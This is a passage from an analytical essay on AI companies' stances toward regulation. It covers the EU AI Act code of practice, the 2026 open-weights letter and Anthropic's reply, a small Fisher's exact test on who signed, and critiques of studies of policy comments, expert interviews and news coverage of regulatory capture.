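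The commitment is also fairly loose. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission said it would consider companies to be acting in good faith even if they hadn't put every measure in place immediately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

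A signature on the code is poor evidence that a company wanted the AI Act. It mostly shows that the company thought the code was the easiest way to comply with a law it already had to obey. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The Commission's later list has 21, including all five of those companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Nvidia and Hugging Face aren't on the list, though the Commission names only signatories that agree to be listed.

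Refusing to sign says more about a company's preferences, because it means giving up the easier route.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He said it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said it would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on it.

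Meta and Mistral both released their main models as open weights, but Mistral signed the code and Meta didn't. Kaplan didn't mention open weights in his statement or identify the uncertainties and excessive measures he objected to, so the statement doesn't support the conclusion that the code was harder on open models.

Size may better explain why Meta refused the code and Mistral signed it. A company that refuses has to design its own way of proving compliance and defend it to officials. Meta can easily pay lawyers to do this, while Mistral, a much smaller company, would probably find it harder. Critics of regulation usually say that large companies bear it more easily, and Meta's size also put it in a better position to reject the simpler way of showing compliance that regulators offered.

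In July 2026 Meta announced that it would sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Meta had announced its own approach to labelling in February 2024, so the new code probably required little change. Reinisch still warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Since Meta was willing to sign this code under the same law, its objection in 2025 was evidently to the contents of that year's code.

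xAI's choice is harder to explain by cost. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company's statement that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI thus accepted the chapter written for the most dangerous models and left out the two that apply to everyone.

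This matches Musk's support for SB 1047 and is some evidence that his views on risk influence his company's positions. The evidence isn't strong, because xAI would have had to meet the Act's safety duties anyway, and signing that chapter gave it an easier way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, which makes its safety thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI may simply have expected only the copyright chapter to conflict with how it collects training data.

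### Mistral's signature

Mistral is the most useful case because it signed the code even though its business and its leaders' opinions both predicted that it would refuse. It gives its main models away, so it can't monitor most of their users. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks extreme risks from AI are science fiction. In 2023, Mistral lobbied against rules for models. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* lists it among the European companies that had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, which the Commission declined to do. Mistral had already signed the code by the time Meta announced its refusal, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

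Signing the code does not show that Mistral had changed its mind about the AI Act. A company that dislikes a law can lobby to postpone it, lose, and then choose the cheapest way to comply. The code was also voluntary, which made it closer to what France, Germany and Italy had proposed in 2023 than to the binding duties they had opposed. Mistral also sells to large European organisations, which probably prefer a supplier that regulators regard as cooperative.

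Signing also doesn't show that Mistral keeps its commitments. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it joined other developers in promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that it still hadn't done so by June 2026. It also didn't take part in the G7's reporting scheme for advanced AI, where companies answer detailed questions about their safety practices and the answers are published in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did. That scheme doesn't help a company prove that it complies with the AI Act, so Mistral had less to gain from it than from the code. Mistral may have given EU officials documents that it hasn't published, but its public record suggests that it is more willing to sign commitments than to carry them out.

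The code counts against one simple version of the theory that business models determine a company's stance, in which releasing weights makes a developer reject frontier safety rules. Meta and Mistral were the two large developers most committed to open weights in July 2025, but Mistral signed the code and Meta refused. Among the closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed one of its three chapters.

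### From Kimi K3 to the open-weights letter

The events that led to the open-weights letter began on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that rivalled the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes it as approaching the American frontier "at a fraction of the cost". The release was bad news for companies that charge for access to closed models. It also unsettled investors, as Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

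Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. A developer can use this method to get much of a stronger model's ability without the cost of developing it from scratch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the White House said the copied model was Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the charge. He credited Kimi K3's performance to an original design, 吕 (2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

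The letter appeared on 24 July, while American officials were also considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, though it never mentions China or Moonshot. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It defends distillation as a common technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern.

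On safety, the letter says that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it also says that attackers already have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in an open model. Finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded, however. The letter adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which is a reasonable concern.

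The letter's demands are vague. It doesn't define a premature restriction, name a bill, or say whether governments should test powerful models before release. It also calls for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", so a company could sign it and still support mandatory testing. Signing didn't oblige anyone to release a model.

### Who signed, and when

The first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, along with the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Most had a clear commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and 吕 reports that the company announced plans in March to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. Many startups depend on other companies' open models, and their investors need those startups to succeed.

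Replit, a signatory, builds its service on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026) for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone would welcome. Forlini suspects that business interests lie behind much of the talk about democracy and American leadership, though she allows that some of the concern is genuine.

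Microsoft is a less obvious supporter because it owns a large share of OpenAI. 吕 interprets its signature as a hedge, since Microsoft also rents computers to customers who run open models and doesn't want to depend on a single closed supplier. In 2023 Microsoft had supported licences for the most capable models, which would have been hard to reconcile with unrestricted open weights.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were missing from the first list of signatories. Constantin described the first three as "the closed-model leaders who would gain most from a crackdown". That conclusion seemed reasonable on Friday afternoon but soon looked less convincing.

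OpenAI signed within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted its absence early on Friday afternoon in New York. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on Saturday, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. By Sunday Google had joined and there were 50, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). SpaceX also joined over the weekend. When the letter came out, Musk said on X that he fully supported it, so the delay doesn't suggest he had doubts.

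Amazon was not among the first to sign the open-weights letter, but it signed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found it among 235 signatories on 2 August. Forbes, as cited by IT之家, attributed the delay to Amazon's position as Anthropic's largest investor. However, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, and two of them were among the first to sign.

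The August list has about 270 names. Many of the new signatories, such as Uber, Spotify and Comcast, are better known as users of AI than as developers of frontier models. Of the eleven companies compared here, only Anthropic is not on the list.

### Anthropic's reply

Critics offered explanations for Anthropic's absence. Sacks wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop until it had managed to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said that open weights competed with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei replied in a 27 July post, published by Anthropic, that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

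Amodei argued that a ban would do little to address his two main fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether American businesses use Chinese models doesn't affect that risk, and the most dangerous model might be one that China never releases. His second fear is that someone will use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Open models may carry a higher risk of this, but law-abiding American companies are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

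He proposed three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- **Action on distillation.** The government should deter companies from copying American models on an industrial scale. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within months of the American frontier, though it can't put them ahead.
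- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access, competition and customer control. He also agreed that the law should deal with distillation through targeted measures. But he disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he worried that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

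Amodei's rejection of a ban is evidence against the capture hypothesis, because a ban would have removed cheap Chinese rivals from Anthropic's home market almost at once. His alternatives, chip controls and action on distillation, weaken that evidence. If they worked, Chinese developers would have fewer good models to release, and Anthropic would face less competition without a ban. Anthropic also has a direct commercial grievance if Moonshot copied Fable.

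Other facts fit a sincere concern better. Amodei had made the same case in an essay six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed. Chip controls also reduce Nvidia's sales, and a company that cared only about money might have avoided a quarrel with Nvidia, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. His concern about secret military models would also be an odd pretext for attacking open weights, since those models wouldn't be open.

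The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable and Mythos in June, Anthropic objected that other models already had the capability in question. The letter's supporters could make the same objection to a ban on Chinese models. But The Next Web itself noted that the cases differ, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it still controlled. The Next Web also complained that Anthropic had stayed silent, which was no longer true once Amodei published his post.

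### A test on six developers

The letter's first list appears to divide the industry neatly by business model. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small samples, holds the number of signatories fixed and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this lopsided if signing were unrelated to business model.

Take six developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access to their own closed frontier models. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral depend less on such sales. When the letter appeared, none of the first three had signed and all of the second three had. There are 20 ways to choose three signatories from six companies, and only one of them gives exactly Meta, Microsoft and Mistral:

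p = [C(3,0) × C(3,3)] ÷ C(6,3) = (1 × 1) ÷ 20 = 0.05

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k companies from n. The test is one-sided and counts only splits in which the closed developers sign less often. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction would double the p-value to 0.10. With three companies of each type, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, so even a perfect pattern only just reaches the usual 5% standard.

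After the weekend, Anthropic was the only one of the six that hadn't signed the letter. A single holdout chosen at random would be a closed developer half the time, so p rises to 1/2. Meta was the only one of the six to refuse the EU code, and a random holdout would likewise be an open developer half the time. With three companies in each group, a single holdout can't provide statistical evidence that the groups differ.

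xAI's best models are closed, so it belongs in the same group as OpenAI. Amazon could go in either group because it sells its own closed Nova models but is also a cloud partner, like Microsoft. The table shows the one-sided results, assuming that Amazon had still not signed by the end of the weekend.

| Developers compared | At launch | After the weekend | August list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
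| With xAI and Amazon, both counted as closed developers | 1/56 ≈ 0.02 | 10/28 ≈ 0.36 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| With xAI as a closed developer and Amazon grouped with Microsoft | 4/56 ≈ 0.07 | 22/28 ≈ 0.79 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

How we label Amazon determines whether adding the two companies makes the launch pattern look stronger or weaker. By August the choice hardly matters, because no version gives a surprising result.

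The same objection applies to the original six. Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising. If we group companies by their main source of revenue, Google moves to Meta's group and the launch result becomes 4/20, or 0.20. If we group them by whether their best model is open, Meta and Microsoft join the closed developers, only Mistral remains in the open group, and the result is 1/2, or 0.50. The grouping that gives 0.05 is defensible, but someone who had already seen the list of signatories could easily choose it because it gives that result.

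The small number of companies makes any of these results fragile, but the timing is a bigger problem. The striking figure is based on a list of signatories that was accurate for about a day. It may reflect which companies the organisers approached first, or whose lawyers approved the letter fastest, as much as which companies supported it.

### Why OpenAI and Google signed late

The late signatures could reflect real agreement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July, the day before the letter appeared, that "having more models is a good thing". In *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 writes that Altman welcomed Huang's post on 24 July, when OpenAI had not yet signed, and said he hoped America would win in both open-source and proprietary AI. OpenAI and Google also release some open-weight models. SmarterX, an AI training company, says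 people have downloaded Google's Gemma models more than 300 million times.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to oppose a ban. Brockman said the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared more government control over which models companies could offer. If officials could ban a Chinese model for being too capable and too widely available, they might later restrict an American one. So OpenAI could sincerely oppose a ban without caring much about open weights.

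The other possibility is that the two companies signed to protect their reputations. Axios reported on 22 July, two days before the letter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open models. At the time, OpenAI's spokesperson called for a national framework to "evaluate new models quickly". The letter proved popular, and journalists began listing the companies that hadn't signed. Signing ended the criticism and required almost nothing of the companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* describes how little attention OpenAI drew to its decision.

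Google gave up little by signing the open-weights letter, because it can support delayed releases of older models indefinitely without threatening its main AI business. SmarterX estimates that Google typically waits 12 to 18 months before releasing the weights of a former frontier model. By then, its newest closed model is well ahead of the released one.

The Next Web says that OpenAI and Google didn't sign the letter at first for the same reason as Anthropic and then "changed their minds over a weekend", but it gives no evidence of why they held back. A large company may need a few days to approve a public letter. OpenAI's leaders had made friendly remarks before the company signed, which suggests that it didn't have to change its mind.

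Both explanations are probably partly right. The letter was vague enough for OpenAI and Google to agree with it, and the criticism gave them a reason to say so quickly. Their signatures don't show whether either company would support open weights when doing so was expensive. A commitment to release the weights of a current frontier model would be a costly signal, an act expensive enough to reveal a preference better than a statement does, but signing the letter did not require one.

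Anthropic was preparing for an IPO when Sacks and several prominent investors publicly attacked it for refusing to sign the letter. If it had wanted only to protect its closed models, the easiest course would have been to sign with OpenAI and Google and keep lobbying for chip controls and testing, which the letter did not rule out. It refused over safety claims that Amodei says he thinks are wrong. This fits the belief hypothesis better than the capture hypothesis, though a company known for its focus on safety could also damage its reputation by endorsing the claim that openness makes AI safer.

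Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter also makes it look further from OpenAI on regulation than it is. The two companies wanted many of the same rules. Amodei opposed the ban that had prompted the letter, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory federal testing of the most capable models a month before it signed.

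## Studies of policy submissions, interviews and news reports

The state bills, the EU code and the open-weights letter show the positions of only about eleven companies. Academic researchers have studied larger samples, including thousands of comments to the US government, hundreds of answers to an EU questionnaire, 17 interviews and 100 news articles. But most of the extra data comes from people and organisations that don't develop frontier AI, so these studies add much less evidence about the developers than their size suggests.

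### How Harvard researchers sorted 10,068 comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain, following an executive order that called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House received 10,068 comments. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all the comments and read 45 closely.

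The researchers first gave the task to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed about 99% of the time on what type of institution wrote a comment, and about 85% of the time on its "worldview". The researchers chose Gemini for the full set because it cost much less. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" That left 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", which included private individuals.

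Gemini could give each comment two of six worldview labels:

- An **Accelerationist** wants fast development and little regulation, and often sees rules as a barrier to progress.
- A **Responsible AI Advocate** emphasizes fairness, accountability and transparency.
- An **Open AI Innovator** supports open-source models, open data and public access to AI infrastructure.
- A **Safety Advocate** gives priority to preventing long-term and catastrophic harm from advanced AI.
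- **Public Interest AI** covers commenters concerned with public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties.
- A **National Security Hawk** treats AI as a strategic asset in defence and international competition.

The agreement rates are weaker evidence of the models' accuracy than they seem. The instructions to the models listed the 16 Big Tech companies by name, so recognising them took little judgement. Civil society wrote 97% of the comments that the researchers kept, so labelling every comment as civil society would have been right 97% of the time, only slightly less than an agreement rate of 99%.

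The 85% figure is more informative, because choosing a worldview is harder. But it measures agreement between two models, and both can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand, for example by moving a Microsoft engineer's personal comment out of the Big Tech category. They don't report how often human coders would have chosen the same labels. They also say they refined the instructions after comparing the models, but they give no agreement rate for the final version.

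Some of the labels overlap. The instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical Accelerationist phrase, but also required the model to label a comment National Security Hawk if it stressed American leadership in a global race. A company that argued against regulation because China might win could fit either label. Many companies had reason to argue this way, since the White House had asked for advice on preserving American leadership.

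### Where the large companies fell

The 45 comments that Carvão and colleagues read themselves are more useful for comparing developers. They found two camps among the large companies. Traditional suppliers of business technology, such as Microsoft, IBM and Intel, mostly presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Frontier labs and internet platforms, such as OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, leaned towards accelerationism, with the notable exception of Anthropic, which put safety first.

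The table below compares the main labels from the close reading with the companies' positions on the strictest and the most recent of the four state bills. It covers the six companies that appear both in the Harvard study and among the eleven in this dispute.

| Company | Main labels, 2025 | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety Advocate; National Security Hawk | Support | Support |
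| OpenAI | Accelerationist | Oppose | Support |
| Google | Responsible AI Advocate in one passage, Accelerationist in another | Oppose | Opposed through an association |
| Meta | Accelerationist; Open AI Innovator | Oppose | Opposed through an association |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Advocate; National Security Hawk | Oppose | No public stance |
| Amazon | Accelerationist; National Security Hawk | Opposed through an association | Opposed through an association |

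The labels don't match the division between open and closed models. OpenAI kept its best models closed and Meta released its main ones, yet both were labelled Accelerationists. Anthropic and OpenAI sold much the same product but had different labels.

The distinction between business suppliers and the rest looks more promising, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft and Amazon fell into different camps. Microsoft wrote that customers would adopt AI widely only if they trusted how it performed, so a company that sells to cautious businesses may find it profitable to talk about responsibility. Amazon sells to businesses too, renting them computers and AI models. But elsewhere in the paper, Carvão and colleagues group the two companies together as supporters of voluntary frameworks for managing risk.

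The companies' views on open weights matched their business models more closely. Meta opposed export controls on open models, arguing that they would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". IBM said that outside scrutiny of open models made it more likely that someone would find and fix their flaws. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and said the country needed both.

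Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Such restrictions could hurt open-weight developers, who can't control where people download their models. But Anthropic also warned about the theft of frontier models, which is mainly a danger for closed models, and Carvão and colleagues don't explain which kind of model Anthropic wanted to restrict.

They also say that Amazon viewed openness as a vulnerability, but their evidence is weak. In the passage they quote, Amazon asks the government to consider how AI can improve cyber defence and doesn't mention open models. Amazon later signed the open-weights letter.

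### Why a worldview is not a position on a rule

Ten of the 16 Big Tech companies are not frontier developers, including Uber, Verizon and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Nvidia, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face were not among the 45 companies whose comments the researchers read closely. This leaves about six frontier developers to compare in the 10,068 comments, fewer than in the state bills.

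The study also can't test whether smaller labs differ from large ones, because its Small Tech group combines startups with venture capital firms and large public companies such as Workday and ServiceNow. None of the five Small Tech companies in the close reading is mainly a model developer. Carvão and colleagues conclude that positions "vary by business model, size, and perceived strategic advantage". This may well be true, but it is an untested interpretation of the comments, because they didn't measure any company's business model or strategic advantage.

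The bigger limitation is that a worldview label does not measure support for a specific rule. A company can talk constantly about responsibility and still oppose any legal duty. IBM, one of the clearest Responsible AI Advocates, wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory third-party audits, so it could keep its label while opposing the audits that Illinois later required. OpenAI had the Accelerationist label in 2025 but endorsed those audits a year later. It may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted fewer rules in general but found that one acceptable.

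Policy submissions are also partly evidence of what a company thinks its reader wants. An administration looking for barriers to remove is likely to hear more about barriers than a state legislator drafting a safety bill. OpenAI, for example, warned the White House that a "patchwork of regulations" would slow innovation, an argument the administration already liked.

Anthropic wrote in its comment that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". It also wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, which tested models. The testing request was more informative because it specified a duty, the companies that would bear it and the evidence that would justify it. A company that only wanted to please an administration seeking less regulation would be unlikely to ask for required testing. But Anthropic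 risked little by asking, since the administration's position gave it little reason to expect a mandatory rule soon.

Carvão, a former IBM executive who now invests in startups, and his colleagues used their own judgement to classify organisations. Their label for IBM is flattering, but the quotations from its comment support it. The researchers have published the data from the full set, so others could recode it by business model or by support for particular rules.

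### Businesses in the EU's 2020 consultation

An earlier European study, *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024), did cover specific requirements. It analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses to a public consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, before proposing the AI Act. The analysis excluded private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who didn't identify themselves. Businesses and their associations submitted about 40% of the responses analysed.

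The consultation asked how important mandatory requirements were on six matters: the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six answers to measure how strict a law each respondent wanted. They also averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about the dangers of AI.

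| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, but on average they still said mandatory requirements were important. However, it is easier to call a requirement important before it has been written, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether respondents would accept a fine, an audit or a delay.

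Differences between businesses were much smaller. Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses 4.22, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Technology companies were also 0.4 points less concerned about AI, though this difference fell short of conventional statistical significance. If it is real, technology companies worried less about AI without wanting noticeably weaker rules. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that these companies may have wanted a predictable law. The sample contained only about 50 technology respondents, whose views varied a lot, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

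Tallberg and colleagues didn't test company size, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that large companies favour regulation because they can afford it. They found that individual firms and business associations had similar preferences on regulation, which makes it a little more reasonable to use associations as a guide to business opinion in general.

They also found that the gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Their model predicts a strictness score of about 4.4 for a business in a country with the weakest sector and 4.1 for one in a country with the strongest. This fits the idea that businesses wanted to avoid costs better than the idea that leading AI companies generally wanted strict rules to hold back weaker rivals, because businesses in countries with stronger sectors probably had more AI work for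 the law to regulate. But sector strength is measured by country, so a German car-parts maker gets the same sector score as a German AI startup.

The data are also out of date. In 2020 neither Anthropic nor Mistral existed, and the Commission was asking about AI in general, with no separate rules for frontier developers. The study is good evidence that businesses as a whole prefer lighter regulation than other groups do, but it does little to explain why one developer supports a rule that another opposes.

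### The evidence companies put in their comments

Businesses can also influence regulation by supplying information that officials lack. If companies know far more about AI than regulators do, they might swamp an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. Scholars call this "information capture".

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed comments shorter than two pages and near-identical submissions from mass campaigns, then used Gemini to extract the citations. Unlike the Harvard researchers, they checked the model's output against human work, using 4,813 citation passages they had marked by hand. Gemini recovered about 90% of the sentences containing citations, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct.

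In comments of equal length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make an informal case while their associations make the legal one. Google, Meta and Amazon left most of their opposition to the later state bills to associations, so someone who read only the companies' own comments could miss their most detailed objections.

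In Tran and colleagues' data, about 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Just 38 commenters, from several types of organisation, accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

These results don't distinguish between kinds of AI company, because closed developers, open-weight developers, cloud partners and companies that merely use AI all count as "business/industry". Tran and colleagues also didn't record whether a commenter supported or opposed a proposal, so their study can't show whether a company's business model affects its stance. A researcher could use the same comments to find out.

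### What policy experts said about companies' motives

In a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues asked about motives more directly. They interviewed 17 policy experts for 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February of that year. The experts described the outcomes they feared and discussed how companies influence American AI policy and why some companies ask for regulation. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups.

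Wei and colleagues report four different explanations for companies' support for regulation:

- An analyst of technology policy thought some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety.
- A think-tank leader also believed that some support was genuine, but said that actors with more selfish goals could co-opt it.
- Grantmakers at a technology foundation said large companies might support a rule when a competitor was doing something unpopular, such as mishandling customers' data.
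- A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, which would spare them new costs and force competitors "to be operating at that level".

The staffer's explanation closely matches the benefit Anthropic described when it endorsed SB 53, but it is still an outsider's judgement about the companies. Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. This kept company spokespeople out of the study, but also the people who knew how the companies had made their decisions.

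Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers hadn't yet made their products a commercial success, so protecting them from competition was not a goal. That argument no longer holds, given how much Anthropic now earns. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This point is stronger today. A company that can pay for such a training run can also pay for a safety plan, so the plan's cost is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

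The small number of experts who raised competition doesn't show that the capture hypothesis is wrong. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly through their own contacts, and 17 people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy. The experts also spoke before California, New York or Illinois had passed any of the four frontier bills.

Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation seems to serve their own interests. Their examples include statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Clément Delangue (who runs Hugging Face), all of whom had a stake in open models.

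### How companies influence policy

The experts said much more about methods than about motives. They named agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and what Wei and colleagues call information management in nine. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible methods, which may have prompted some of these answers.

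One expert thought the appearance of agreement across the industry was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Others said large companies may have more control over what a trade association decides. If so, an association can make the view of a few big members look like a consensus.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, political contributions, retaliation against whistleblowers and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. Two people then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found, counting 249 instances.

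Researchers had shared 25 of the 100 articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as stories about those events, which is wrong for the 25 from the forum.

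Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but 3% of the Reuters stories. People moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who study corporate influence naturally share articles about it, so the combined totals exaggerate how often ordinary news reports describe it. Even the Reuters figures measure only what journalists chose to cover, and would leave out private lobbying that no journalist discovered.

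Deciding what counted as a mechanism was also difficult. At first, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one in another 44 and on none in the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. The procedure is reasonable, but another pair of readers might have produced quite different counts.

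The most common arguments in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments into 11 groups, all of which favour less regulation, later regulation or self-regulation. None resembles the fear-mongering that Sacks accuses Anthropic of.

That result fits the view that industry more often tries to block regulation than to obtain it, but it is weak evidence against Sacks. The researchers were looking for ways companies undermine public oversight, so they may not have recorded a call for stricter rules as a capture argument. Many of the instances also concerned privacy, copyright or competition law, where a company's stance may be unrelated to its views on frontier safety.

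### Why influence doesn't reveal motive

Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim to show how much capture occurs or what causes it. Even perfect evidence of how a company influences policy, and whether it succeeds, would not settle the capture hypothesis, which is about why the company wanted that policy.

Suppose two developers each send a lobbyist to persuade a senator to back a bill requiring yearly audits. One developer expects the audits to cost its main rival more than itself, while the other fears that an unaudited model will cause a disaster. A researcher who records their meetings will note that both companies lobbied, and if the bill passes, both will have had influence.

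The same point holds when we treat the meeting as evidence about a single company. Suppose 90% of companies with the first motive would lobby for the audits, and so would 90% of companies with the second. Learning that a company lobbied then tells us nothing about which motive it has:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = odds before

The evidence could help distinguish the two motives only if one made the observed behaviour more likely than the other. Almost any company that cares about a law, for whatever reason, would find it useful to hire a lobbyist, meet an official and fund research. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture doesn't distinguish the motives either, because a sincere company could also persuade officials to adopt a rule that harms the public.

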